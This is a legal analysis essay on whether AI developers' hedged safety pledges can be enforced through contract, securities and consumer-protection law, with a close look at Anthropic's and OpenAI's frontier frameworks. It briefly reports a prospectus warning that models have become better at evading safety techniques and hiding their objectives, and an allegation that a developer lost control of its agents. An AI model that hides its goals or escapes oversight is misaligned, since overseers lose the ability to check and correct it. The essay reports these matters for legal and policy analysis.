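In a contract dispute, a court first asks whether a hedged term is definite enough for it to recognise a breach and choose a remedy. In *Ladas v. California State Automobile Association* (1993), insurance sales staff said their employer had promised to keep their pay in line with its competitors'. A California appeals court found the alleged promise too vague, and said that a promise to "consider" what other companies paid could not create a contractual duty. Pledges to "consider" the advice of safety experts have the same weakness.

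Courts often enforce promises to make an effort, even though these sound equally vague. The brewer Falstaff bought the Ballantine beer brand and promised to use its "best efforts" to maintain high sales, because the seller would receive a royalty on every barrel. It then cut advertising and concentrated on its own profits while Ballantine's sales collapsed. In *Bloor v. Falstaff* (1979), the Second Circuit found that Falstaff had breached the contract. It could not simply disregard sales, though it did not have to bankrupt itself to maintain them. California courts similarly ask how diligent a reasonable person would have been in similar circumstances. If a contract required an AI developer to use "reasonable efforts" to contain its agents, a customer could therefore compare the developer's precautions with those of its competitors.

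Courts also expect parties to use discretion in good faith, but clear wording can override this. In *Third Story Music v. Waits* (1995), a contract allowed Warner to market Tom Waits's early recordings or to "refrain" from doing so. Warner refused to license some of them because Waits objected, and the company that would have earned royalties sued. The California court sided with Warner, which had given something else of value in return for this discretion. A customer who pays for an AI service also gets something of value, whatever the developer decides about safeguards. If the contract expressly leaves that decision to the developer, the customer will struggle to challenge it.

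### Half-truths and risks that have already happened

Sometimes a company can avoid liability by saying nothing. Macquarie Infrastructure ran storage terminals that held a high-sulphur fuel oil, which an international shipping rule was about to make much less useful. It did not discuss the rule with investors. In 2018 it revealed that demand for storage had fallen, and its share price dropped by about 41%. Investors argued that SEC rules had required Macquarie to disclose the problem and that its silence was therefore fraud.

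The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024). Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that the misleading-statements provision of the SEC's main anti-fraud rule covers half-truths but not pure omissions. In her example, a child who ate a whole cake tells a half-truth if he tells his parents he had dessert, and makes a pure omission if he says nothing.

A developer that never mentions its biological weapons tests is therefore safe from this kind of claim, even if its model failed them. But if it announces that it "tested the model for biological risks before release" without mentioning the failure, it has probably told a half-truth. This gives companies some reason to publish less, although the SEC can still act when they omit information its rules require.

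A company's risk warnings can also be half-truths. In 2018, Google discovered that a software bug had exposed private user data on its social network, Google+, for about three years. According to the investors' complaint, an internal memo warned that disclosing the bug would attract regulators' attention, and executives decided to keep quiet. Google's parent company, Alphabet, then told investors in two quarterly reports that its risks had not materially changed. In *In re Alphabet* (2021), the Ninth Circuit let the main claims proceed because warning that something could happen can mislead investors if it has already happened. The court did not accept that fixing the bug had removed the problem.

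*In re Facebook* (2023) took this further. Facebook had warned that improper access to users' data could harm its business, when it allegedly already knew that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused such data. The majority held that investors did not have to show that the business had already suffered. One judge dissented, pointing out that the warning was about harm to the business, which had not yet happened. The Supreme Court agreed to review the case but dismissed it in November 2024 without a ruling, so the decision still binds federal courts in California.

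If OpenAI goes public, it will have to be careful about warning that its agents "may" escape its control, since California alleges that the company has already admitted losing control of them.

### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic has already had to describe its safety risks to public investors. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is dated October 26, and the company filed its third amendment on November 17. According to Anthropic (2026), the SEC declared the registration effective on November 18, and the company priced 980 million shares at $83 each that day. The shares began trading the next day.

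Anthropic is unusually frank in its prospectus, the part of the registration statement that investors receive. The list of risks takes up 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Anthropic warned that its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. It added that its models have become better at evading some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

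Anthropic revised its account of the research threshold twice in two weeks. It originally warned that it "may not identify a significant acceleration" in its progress until afterwards. On November 2, according to Zinner, it added that this had already happened. The Alphabet and Facebook decisions encourage this kind of correction, whatever Anthropic's reason for making it. The November 2 amendment also said that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold, a phrase Rijo (2026) also quotes in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

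By November 10, Anthropic had decided that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Zinner notes that Anthropic removed a sentence saying it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Anthropic did not say which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected. An investor would have trouble challenging this decision under *Omnicare*, because Anthropic openly based it on expectations and said it was still assessing the data.

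Anthropic was less definite about what it would do next, saying it was "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold and would publish further reports, which is consistent with almost any later decision. It was clearer about whether it would slow down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators inside the company, but will not otherwise pace its development unless the rest of the industry does too. An investor who bought shares expecting Anthropic to pause alone could hardly claim that the company had promised to do so.

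Anthropic avoided giving its own opinion on the gravest risk. In a passage quoted in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026), it wrote that "concerns have been raised" inside and outside the company that advanced AI could threaten humanity. This discloses the concern to investors, but not whether management shares it or how likely management considers the danger. The law requires companies to disclose particular kinds of information and not to mislead, which is a narrower duty than Lansing suggests in describing SEC filings as documents in which companies must tell the whole truth.

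### Which rules apply to the prospectus

The most important rule is section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which covers registration statements and is much stricter than the law on securities fraud. An investor must show that the statement was false or misleading on a material point, or omitted a material fact that the rules required. The investor does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone, or generally that they read the document. Directors and underwriters (the banks that sell the shares) can defend themselves by showing they investigated carefully, but the company cannot.

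Courts judge a registration statement as it stood when it took effect. For Anthropic, that means the version of November 18. An investor therefore cannot win a section 11 claim over a sentence the company had corrected by then. Claimants must also show that their shares came from the offering.

The statutory safe harbour does not protect the prospectus because this was an IPO. Anthropic can still argue under the "bespeaks caution" doctrine that its warnings protect its forecasts, and those warnings are much more specific than the ones in *Slayton*. They offer less protection if a risk had already materialised. For example, if Anthropic already knew on November 18 that it had become worse at measuring alignment, saying that this "may" happen could have been misleading.

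Anthropic now reports to the SEC, so it can use the safe harbour for forecasts in its future safety posts, and investors who sue over those posts will normally have to prove intent or recklessness.

### Securities law pays investors, not the public

Suppose an investor bought shares in the offering at $83, and the price fell to $50 after the public learned of a safety failure that the prospectus had concealed. If the investor sold at $50, they could recover up to $33 a share under section 11, less any part of the fall that Anthropic proved had another cause. Someone injured in the failure would receive nothing from this claim. If the share price stayed above $83, even investors would recover nothing, however serious the failure was.

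*Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) argues that AI companies should publish a second prospectus about the risks to everyone other than investors. Investors' lawsuits can help the public indirectly by uncovering documents and making it expensive to mislead people, but a company could satisfy its investors by disclosing a danger without reducing it.

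Anthropic's legal form does not change this. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against its public mission and the interests of people its conduct affects. But under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that balance. Ordinary shareholders cannot easily vote through a change of policy either, because the founders' special share carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters.

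### One sentence with four hedges

The table shows a statement about monitoring with the four hedges added one at a time. Each row is a hypothetical case in which a company already listed on a stock exchange makes the statement in a blog post and an investor sues for fraud. The investor must always prove the other usual elements too, such as materiality and loss.

| Wording | What the investor must prove about the statement |
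|---|---|
| "Our monitors cover every internal test." | At least one internal test was unmonitored |
| "**We believe** our monitors cover every internal test." | A test was unmonitored, and the company either did not believe its statement or hid facts that undermined it, such as logs showing gaps |
| "We believe our monitors **will** cover every internal test." | The people responsible already knew that some tests would be unmonitored; if the company labelled the forecast and attached meaningful warnings, even this is not enough |
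| "We believe our monitors will cover every internal test **where appropriate**." | They also knew that those tests would include some for which monitoring was appropriate |
| "We believe our monitors will **sufficiently** cover every internal test where appropriate." | They also knew that the monitoring would fall below some standard of sufficiency that a court could identify |

The investor could use computer logs to prove the first statement false. To challenge the last, the investor would need evidence of what managers knew, and probably an expert to say which tests needed monitoring and how much. A customer suing for breach of contract would be no better off, because a belief about future monitoring is barely a promise.

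The last statement still implies that the company has monitors and intends to use them. If it had none and no plans to install any, an investor could argue that it had misrepresented a present fact, which neither the safe harbour nor the word "sufficiently" would excuse.

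## Contract law and promises the maker may change

A company that promises without hedging to monitor every internal test may still be free to drop the promise a month later. Contract law exists largely to stop people from backing out of inconvenient promises, but most safety pledges are not contracts. Even when a pledge is part of a contract, the company may have kept the power to amend it, and the other side must then show that this power is limited.

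### Why a published policy is usually not a contract

To form a contract, one side must accept the other's offer, and each must give something in exchange, which lawyers call *consideration*. It can be money, a promise, or an act the other side requested. The Carbolic Smoke Ball Company made its offer to the whole world, and Carlill accepted by using the inhaler as directed in the advertisement. Developers rarely request anything from the readers of their safety pledges, and they don't address their published frontier frameworks to anyone in particular.

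Airline passengers faced this problem when they sued over a privacy policy. After the September 11, 2001 attacks, Northwest Airlines gave NASA its passengers' names, addresses, credit card numbers and itineraries for airline security research, without telling the passengers. Yet in the December 2001 version of its *Privacy Policy*, the company had assured users of its booking website that they were "in complete control" of their travel planning, including the use of the information they provided.

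In *Dyer v. Northwest Airlines Corporations* (2004), Judge Hovland dismissed the passengers' contract claim, writing that broad statements of company policy do not generally create contracts. The passengers also had not alleged that they read the policy, and had not identified any loss from the breach. Contract law does not normally require claimants to prove that they relied on a promise, but the missing allegation that they read the policy still mattered because people cannot accept an offer they have never seen.

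The ruling carries less weight because the passengers did not defend their contract claim and had already asked to drop it. But most customers of an AI company would face the same problems. Few have read a frontier framework, and a customer whose chatbot kept working would struggle to show a loss from an unmonitored test.

A company can also rule out a contract explicitly. *Do We Have a Contract*, a commentary by the law firm FBT Gibbons, describes a case that Delta Air Lines won because its privacy policy disclaimed any contractual relationship with customers. An AI developer could add the same disclaimer to its framework, although journalists would probably notice.

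### Outsiders who want to enforce someone else's contract

People can sometimes enforce a contract they did not sign if the parties meant it to benefit them. Workers at Wal-Mart's supplier factories in China, Bangladesh, Indonesia, Swaziland and Nicaragua tried to enforce the company's supply contracts against it. The contracts included a code of conduct on pay, hours, forced labour and child labour. The code also said that Wal-Mart "will undertake affirmative measures, such as on-site inspection" to monitor the suppliers.

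The workers alleged that this monitoring was largely a sham, with only 8% of audits in 2004 unannounced and inspectors under pressure to write favourable reports. The Ninth Circuit assumed this was true and still ruled against them in 2009 (*Doe I v. Wal-Mart Stores, Inc*, on FindLaw). It held that Wal-Mart had reserved a right to inspect the factories but had not accepted a duty to inspect them. The sentence appeared under the heading "Right of Inspection", and the contract penalised suppliers for breaking the code but set no penalty for Wal-Mart if it failed to inspect.

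The trial judge, Guilford, had doubted that anyone asked Wal-Mart to take on such a duty. Suppliers had little reason to bargain for inspections of their own factories, and the law firm Proskauer reports that Guilford found it difficult even to articulate the idea that they had extracted such a promise. Drafting specialists still criticised Wal-Mart's use of "will". Adams Drafting's *Wal-Mart Case Raises Issue of Categories of Contract Language* argues that the sentence would have made more sense if Wal-Mart had worded it as discretionary.

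Carrying out inspections did not create a duty either. The workers argued that Wal-Mart had taken on the job of protecting them and done it carelessly, but the court called any inspections "gratuitous".

Suppose an AI developer's contract with its business customers says that it "will monitor" their use of a model for attempts to make weapons. Someone injured by a customer's misuse might claim that the monitoring was meant to protect them. The developer would reply that its customers never bargained to be monitored, so the sentence gave it only a right to monitor, and *Wal-Mart* makes that reply a strong one.

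### Promissory estoppel

*Promissory estoppel* lets a court enforce a promise even though the claimant gave nothing in return, if the claimant reasonably acted on it and would otherwise suffer an injustice. In California, the claimant must show that the promise was clear and unambiguous, that they relied on it, that their reliance was reasonable and foreseeable, and that they lost something as a result.

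The leading California case is *Drennan v. Star Paving* (1958). Star Paving offered to do a school's paving for about $7,100, and Drennan, the general contractor, used that figure to calculate its own bid. After Drennan won the job, Star Paving said it had made a mistake and refused to work at that price. Drennan had to pay another firm about $10,900. The California Supreme Court made Star Paving pay the difference, even though Drennan had not accepted the offer before Star Paving tried to withdraw it.

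Safety pledges are usually much less definite than a price for paving a school. A promise of "appropriate" safeguards is unlikely to count as clear and unambiguous, and a company that warned readers it might change the pledge can argue that nobody should have relied on it. Members of the public have a more basic difficulty, because they have generally done nothing in response to the pledge, and feeling reassured by it does not give them a claim.

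An employee might have a better case. Suppose a developer told a job candidate that its safety team would receive a fifth of its computing power for the next four years, and the candidate gave up a well-paid post elsewhere to join that team. If the developer withdrew the computing power after six months, the employee could point to a specific promise, a foreseeable decision to change jobs because of it, and lost pay. Even then, a court could limit the award to what the employee lost by moving, and would be unlikely to order the developer to supply the computing power.

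### Illusory promises

A person who says "I will paint your house if I feel like it" has made an *illusory promise*. The words look like a promise but leave performance entirely to the speaker's choice, so no contract arises. A company can do the same less obviously with a *unilateral amendment clause*, which lets it change a pledge without anyone else's consent. If it promises to monitor every test but may delete that promise whenever it likes, it has arguably promised nothing.

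In *Harris v. Blockbuster Inc* (Lynn, 2009), a federal judge in Texas applied this rule to a video rental company. Blockbuster's website had been passing customers' film choices to Facebook, which showed them to the customers' friends. The customers sued under a federal privacy law that provides for $2,500 per violation. Blockbuster replied that they had agreed to settle disputes by private arbitration and to give up class actions. They had ticked a box accepting its terms. Those terms allowed Blockbuster to change them "at any time, and at its sole discretion", with or without notice.

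Judge Lynn refused to enforce the arbitration clause because nothing in the terms prevented Blockbuster from changing it after a dispute had arisen and applying the new version to that dispute. Blockbuster had not tried to do this, but Lynn decided that having the power was enough.

Lynn relied on an appeals court ruling about Amway, a seller of household products. Amway had to publish its amendments before they took effect, but it could apply them to earlier events, so the court held that its arbitration clause was illusory too. Both courts contrasted this with a clause that the Texas Supreme Court had upheld, used by the engineering company Halliburton. Halliburton could not apply an amendment to a dispute it already knew about, and it had to give employees ten days' notice before ending the arbitration scheme.

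The rule helped Blockbuster's customers because they wanted to escape the arbitration clause, but it would hurt a customer who wants to enforce a safety pledge. If a judge finds the pledge illusory, the developer benefits from having written a one-sided clause. Lynn's ruling concerned only the arbitration clause, so the rest of the developer's agreement might well survive, and the customer could still have to pay for the service.

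### Changes the customer never heard about

A company usually cannot change a binding contract just by posting a new version online. Joe Douglas bought long-distance telephone service from America Online, which later sold that business to Talk America. Talk America added charges, an arbitration clause, a ban on class actions and a clause choosing New York law. It posted the revised contract on its website but, according to Douglas, never told him. He paid automatically by credit card and used the service for four years before he learned of the charges.

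In *Douglas v. US District Court* (2007), the Ninth Circuit held that a revised contract is only an offer, which does not bind customers until they accept it. Douglas's continued use of the service could count as acceptance, if at all, only after he received proper notice of the changes. Customers have no duty to keep checking a company's website for new terms. The court pointed out that Douglas would have had to visit every day and compare each word with his existing contract.

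Suppose a hospital's contract with an AI developer incorporated the developer's framework as it stood at signing. If the developer later posted a weaker framework without telling the hospital, *Douglas* suggests that the original version would still apply. The answer is less certain if the hospital had agreed to the framework "as updated from time to time". Goldman's *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Contract Amendment Without Notice* observes that the *Douglas* opinion leaves unclear whether parties can agree at the outset to a different rule.

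### How Pacific Bell withdrew a promise of job security

In a case about job security, the California Supreme Court considered a company's power to withdraw its own policy. In 1986, the telephone company Pacific Bell told its managers that if it eliminated their jobs, it would retrain them and move them to other management positions. It said it would maintain the policy as long as there was "no change that will materially affect Pacific Bell's business plan achievement". In the accompanying questions and answers, it explained that such a change meant "a serious financial situation" and was not meant as an "easy out".

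In January 1990, Pacific Bell's chief executive warned managers that the company might not be able to keep the policy. In October 1991, the company announced that it would end the policy on April 1, 1992, to become more flexible and competitive. It offered better pensions to managers who stayed and severance pay to those who resigned.

Sixty former managers sued Pacific Bell. The 52 who had signed away their claims lost. The other eight won their contract claim in the trial court, where Pacific Bell chose not to argue that its business had changed in the way it had described. The Ninth Circuit then asked the California Supreme Court whether a company could withdraw such a policy before the event that was supposed to end it.

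By four votes to three, the California court said yes. Justice Chin (2000), in *Asmus v. Pacific Bell*, held that an employer may end a policy of indefinite duration if it meets three conditions:

- it has kept the policy in force for a reasonable time;
- it gives reasonable notice of the change;
- it does not interfere with *vested benefits*, meaning those that employees have already earned, such as a pension.

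Pacific Bell had kept its policy for almost six years and gave at least five months' notice. Chin did not accept that job security was a vested benefit.

The managers argued that the policy did not have an indefinite duration, because Pacific Bell had said what would end it. Chin replied that an event fixes a contract's duration only if people can ascertain whether it has happened, and that nobody could reasonably measure a change in "business plan achievement". This reasoning is worrying for anyone who relies on a safety pledge, because the vagueness of Pacific Bell's exit condition allowed the company to end the policy without waiting for that condition to occur.

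The managers also said that if Pacific Bell could end the policy at will, its promise had been illusory from the start. Chin agreed that an unlimited right to change a contract would make it unenforceable. But Pacific Bell's right was limited by requirements such as fairness and reasonable notice, and the company had to obey the policy while it was in force. In Chin's view, the managers had accepted the change by continuing to work, so Pacific Bell did not have to give them anything extra in exchange.

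Chief Justice George dissented, joined by Justices Mosk and Kennard. George thought a large company could easily measure its own earnings and rate of return, and noted that Pacific Bell had called the condition "a specific economic standard". The company had also conceded that the condition had not occurred. California courts had enforced looser conditions before, including a term in a 1901 case that a distributor's contract would last as long as the goods found "ready sale" on the West Coast.

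George also objected, more broadly, that continuing to work does not show that an employee agrees to lose a protection, because the only alternative is to resign and lose it anyway. Pacific Bell had used the promise to keep managers when other jobs were plentiful, then withdrew it when the managers needed it most. George would have required the company to obtain their consent and give them something new in return.

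Courts in Arizona, Illinois and Connecticut have agreed with George. In the Arizona case, an employer dropped a rule protecting its longest-serving workers from layoffs, and ten days later laid off the employees who brought the case. But most state courts that have considered the question agree with Chin that employers need some way to adapt their policies.

George's reading of Pacific Bell's words was better, because the company had explained them in detail and later admitted that the condition had not been met. But Chin's opinion is still the law in California. The Ninth Circuit followed it in a later ruling in *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* and decided the remaining claims in the company's favour.

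Suppose an AI developer promised its employees that it would pay for outside safety tests "as long as competitive conditions allow". A California court would probably find that condition impossible to measure and let the developer stop paying after a reasonable time and with reasonable notice. A promise to pay until the end of 2028 would be much harder to end early. Ordinary readers of the developer's website could not demand even notice under *Asmus*, because they have no contract with the company. They would have to rely on a statute such as SB 53, which requires large developers to publish and justify material changes.

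### How good faith limits a power to amend

California law implies a duty of good faith and fair dealing in every contract, so neither side may unfairly deprive the other of the agreement's benefits. This duty can save a promise that would otherwise be illusory. In *24 Hour Fitness v. Superior Court* (1998), an employee argued that the arbitration agreement in a staff handbook was illusory because the employer had reserved the power to change the handbook. The California Court of Appeal disagreed, because the employer had to use that power fairly and in good faith.

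This reasoning is somewhat circular. The promise would be illusory because the company has accepted no limit on its power, so the judge supplies a limit and then finds that the promise is real. Lynn, applying Texas law, did not supply one for Blockbuster. A promise subject to a broad power to amend can therefore be unenforceable in Texas but enforceable in California.

Good faith can also restrict what a company adds. Bank of America had the right to change its credit card terms and used it to add an arbitration clause, announced in leaflets enclosed with customers' bills. In *Badie v. Bank of America* (1998), the Court of Appeal refused to enforce the clause against existing customers. The original agreements had no terms on resolving disputes, so customers could not have expected the bank to use its power in this way.

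However, as the Tom Waits case showed, courts will not normally use good faith to contradict what a contract expressly says. That court would have restricted Warner's express discretion only if the contract would otherwise have been illusory. In *Peleg v. Neiman Marcus* (2012), an employer reserved the power to apply amendments to claims that employees already had but had not yet filed. The Court of Appeal said that good faith could not override such an express term, so the arbitration agreement was illusory.

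The duty also does not guarantee a good outcome. In *Guz v. Bechtel* (2000), the California Supreme Court held that the duty "cannot impose substantive duties or limits" beyond the contract's specific terms, a passage later quoted in the Guam case *Quijano v. Atkins-Kroll, Inc.* An AI developer that promised a customer weekly security tests, then moved to monthly tests because they caught just as many faults, would probably be acting in good faith. The developer would find it harder to argue good faith if it dropped the tests the day before releasing a model that it knew would fail them.

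### Changing the rules after people have relied on them

Consumer protection law can restrict amendments even without a contract. In 2004, the FTC brought its first case over a material change to a privacy policy, against Gateway Learning, the seller of "Hooked on Phonics" reading products. Gateway had told customers that it did not "sell, rent or loan" their personal information without explicit consent, and that it would notify them of material changes.

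According to the complaint in the FTC's *In the Matter of Gateway Learning Corp* (2004), the company began renting customers' information to marketers in April 2003, including their names, addresses and purchases, and their children's gender and age range. On June 20, it posted a new policy that allowed the practice. It did not alert customers to the change, and it continued to rent out information collected under the old policy. It had earned roughly $4,608 by the time it suspended the rentals on about July 1.

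The FTC alleged that Gateway had deceived customers both by breaking its promise not to share their information and by failing to notify them. It also alleged that applying the new policy to old information was unfair. Under the FTC's test, a practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. Parents could refuse to give Gateway more information after June 20, but they could not take back what they had already given.

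Under the FTC's final order, Gateway had to give up the $4,608 and get customers' express consent before applying any material change in its privacy policy to information it already held. Gateway settled without admitting it had broken the law, so no court tested the FTC's theory in this case.

FTC staff repeated the theory for AI companies in two 2024 posts. In January, they warned companies that sell access to their models not to use customers' data for new purposes without clear notice and express consent. In February, they warned that it may be unfair or deceptive for a company to loosen its data practices, for example by training AI on customers' data, and disclose the change only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to its terms. They cited *Gateway* and a 2023 case against a genetic testing company that had widened its data sharing in the same way.

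These warnings date from when Lina Khan led the FTC and may not reflect the agency's current priorities. Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan's Thoughts on AI* reports that the agency later removed at least three of her staff's posts on AI. The agency's 2026 proposal on AI instead addresses companies that alter their models' answers to comply with state laws, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. But the posts only explained a law that Congress has not repealed, so a future commission could bring another case like *Gateway*.

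The theory fits some safety pledges better than others. A business might pay for a year's access because the developer promised to monitor its AI agents. If the developer stops monitoring in the third month and keeps the money, the business is in a similar position to Gateway's customers. A user who pays monthly and receives a clear warning can avoid the injury more easily by cancelling. The theory is weakest for a pledge about models the company has not built yet, since customers have usually given nothing in return for it.

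The FTC can also easily check whether a company has kept a promise to announce changes. Gateway's failure to notify customers was a separate deception, which the agency could establish by looking at the website. If a developer promised to email its customers before weakening a safeguard, then weakened it without emailing them, a deception claim would not require anyone to decide whether the safeguard was adequate.

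### Four kinds of amendment clause

Suppose a hospital pays for a year's access to an AI model from January, and the developer promises in the contract to monitor every request. The developer fails to monitor some requests in May, then amends the contract in June to remove the promise. The table shows how four kinds of clause would probably affect the hospital's claim for the May failures and its right to monitoring for the rest of the year.

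| Clause | Typical wording | Claim over the May failures | Monitoring after June |
|---|---|---|---|
| At will | "We may change these terms at any time, with or without notice." | At risk in Texas, where a court could find the promise illusory, as Lynn did in *Blockbuster*. A California court would probably use good faith to protect the claim | The developer can probably stop, but in California it would have to act in good faith and probably give reasonable notice |
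| On notice | "We may change these terms after 30 days' notice." | Still at risk in Texas if the developer can apply the change to past events, as in the Amway case. Probably safe in California unless the contract expressly allows this | The developer can stop when the 30 days are over |
| Prospective only | "No change applies to events before it takes effect." | Safe, because the contract expressly protects it | The developer can stop once the change takes effect |
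| By consent | "Changes require both parties' written agreement." | Safe unless the hospital agrees to give it up | The developer must continue unless the hospital agrees |

Only the consent clause secures the monitoring for the full year. OpenAI accepted a similar restriction in its memorandum with California's attorney general. If the hospital had only read the promise on the developer's website, it would have no contract claim under any of these clauses and would have to rely on promissory estoppel or consumer protection law.

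## What frontier frameworks reserve the right to do

Many frontier frameworks contain *reservation clauses*, in which the developer keeps the right to depart from, relax or reinterpret its pledges without amending the framework. For example, if a company promises a safeguard unless its competitors do without it, the company can drop the safeguard once they do and still say it kept its word.

The clauses discussed here come mainly from two voluntary documents: version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on July 8, 2026, and version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated April 15, 2025. Each company also has a separate document for SB 53.

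### How Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic had one of the industry's clearest promises to stop. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic described "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless it had safeguards that would keep the risks below acceptable levels. If a model crossed a capability threshold, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to apply a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level. If it could not, it had to hold the model back and pause training more capable ones.

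This promise was never absolute. "Acceptable" was vague, and Anthropic had left the safeguards for its highest levels largely undefined. Anthropic also said in a footnote that it might lower its requirements if a rival crossed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. In May 2025, the month it first applied its third level, Anthropic decided that security at that level no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. Previously, the only insiders it had excluded were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. But outsiders could still ask whether each new model had crossed a threshold and, if so, whether Anthropic had adopted the required safeguards.

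Version 3.0, issued on February 24, 2026, replaced this commitment with two lists. One contains the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what other companies do. The other contains more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The difference matters most for the most dangerous models. If a model could replace the scarce experts a well-funded group would need to develop a new biological weapon, Anthropic recommends that developers protect the model even against well-resourced attackers. That would probably require the fourth of five security levels defined by the think tank RAND. Anthropic itself plans to extend its existing protections to more kinds of misuse and to advise policymakers on detecting the threat. This gap could have been a reason to pause under the old policy, while the new one requires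 Anthropic to discuss it in a public report.

Anthropic justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The company acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

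Anthropic (2026) also gave more practical reasons in its announcement of version 3.0. Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still unclear. More powerful models are also available by the time such studies finish.

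Anthropic added that governments had acted slowly and that companies might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. RAND had described its fifth security level, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but said this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

Chris Painter, METR's policy director, told *Time* that the change was understandable but warned of a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm because there were no fixed thresholds. GovAI was more favourable. It preferred honesty about a company's constraints to commitments the company would not follow in practice, but said the overall effect would depend on how Anthropic used the new policy and how other companies reacted.

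Much of this disagreement depends on whether Anthropic would have paused. If so, the public lost a real protection. Otherwise, the old wording gave people false reassurance, and the public is better off with an accurate account of Anthropic's plans and more detailed reports on its models.

The collective action argument is weaker than Anthropic suggests. A company might not want to pause alone while careless rivals race ahead, but that does not explain why Anthropic had to withdraw its promise before this happened. It could have kept the promise and turned its old footnote into a narrow exception, as OpenAI has done. Every developer can also make the same argument about the others, and if they all do, none will pause. The security argument is more convincing, because if no company can reach RAND's highest security level alone, a promise to wait for it would have meant stopping indefinitely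 or, more probably, rewriting the standard.

Anthropic's customers would have struggled to enforce the old commitment as a contract, for the same reasons as any other published policy. But it was a definite public statement. If Anthropic no longer expected to honour it, leaving it on the website could have exposed the company to a deception claim, so withdrawing it was also the legally cautious choice.

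### Pausing without a promise

After readers questioned the wording of version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it could still pause development whenever it thought that appropriate. The current policy says Anthropic "would strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. Any company is free to pause, so this wording adds no duty.

Anthropic soon used that freedom. On November 30, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next-generation model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. Amodei described the delay as proactive and not a response to an incident.

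News reports differed on what Anthropic had delayed. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) described a delayed release, while *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described a pause in the general release of new advanced models. This matters because a company that delays only a release can still use the model internally, including for its own research. Anyone trying to hold Anthropic to the delay would first have to establish which it had promised.

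Johnson reports that Amodei also said Anthropic could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Anthropic alone decides whether it is satisfied. Its shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement, which suggests investors will tolerate at least a short delay.

Anthropic was therefore willing to delay a model unilaterally, even though it had withdrawn its promise to do so. But if it had released the model on schedule, nobody could have accused it of breaking its policy. How much this matters depends on how far one trusts the company's judgement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, credits it with taking bold stands at substantial cost, but still thinks its safety culture is inadequate. But according to Nolan, several prominent safety researchers have broken with Anthropic in recent months, and a coalition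 organised by the Center for AI Safety declared in November that it was not a safe AI lab.

Amodei (2026) makes a broader promise in his own name. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he writes that he believes AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Because the promise depends on a belief, a claimant would have to show that the company's leaders had privately lost it and carried on anyway.

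### Clauses that depend on competitors

OpenAI has the most explicit competitor clause. It applies if another frontier developer releases a model with "High" or "Critical" capability in one of the areas OpenAI tracks, and does so without comparable safeguards. A model has High capability in biology, for instance, if it gives people with only basic training meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that such a release has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area. OpenAI sets four conditions:

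- it assesses that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the adjustment;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's;
- it shares information to validate that claim.

Outsiders can most easily check the public acknowledgement. If a leaked document showed that OpenAI had used the clause in secret, OpenAI would clearly have broken its framework.

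The requirement to stay more protective than a competitor gives less protection, because the competitor's safeguards set the minimum. Suppose OpenAI's filters blocked 95% of dangerous biology requests and a competitor released an equally capable model whose filters blocked 20%. OpenAI could let its own rate fall to 30% and still be more protective. It would also have to assess that overall risk had not meaningfully increased, but that would be easier to argue after the competitor's release, since people could already get dangerous help elsewhere.

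OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using this clause. Before a release, its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of staff, judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. One factor it considers is the "baseline risk from other deployments". OpenAI could therefore argue that weaker safeguards are sufficient because a rival's deployment has already raised that risk. The framework does not attach the four conditions to this judgement. A critic could reply that the specific clause on competitors should override this general one, which is how courts often interpret contracts. OpenAI could settle the question by applying the four conditions whenever a rival's conduct affects its decision.

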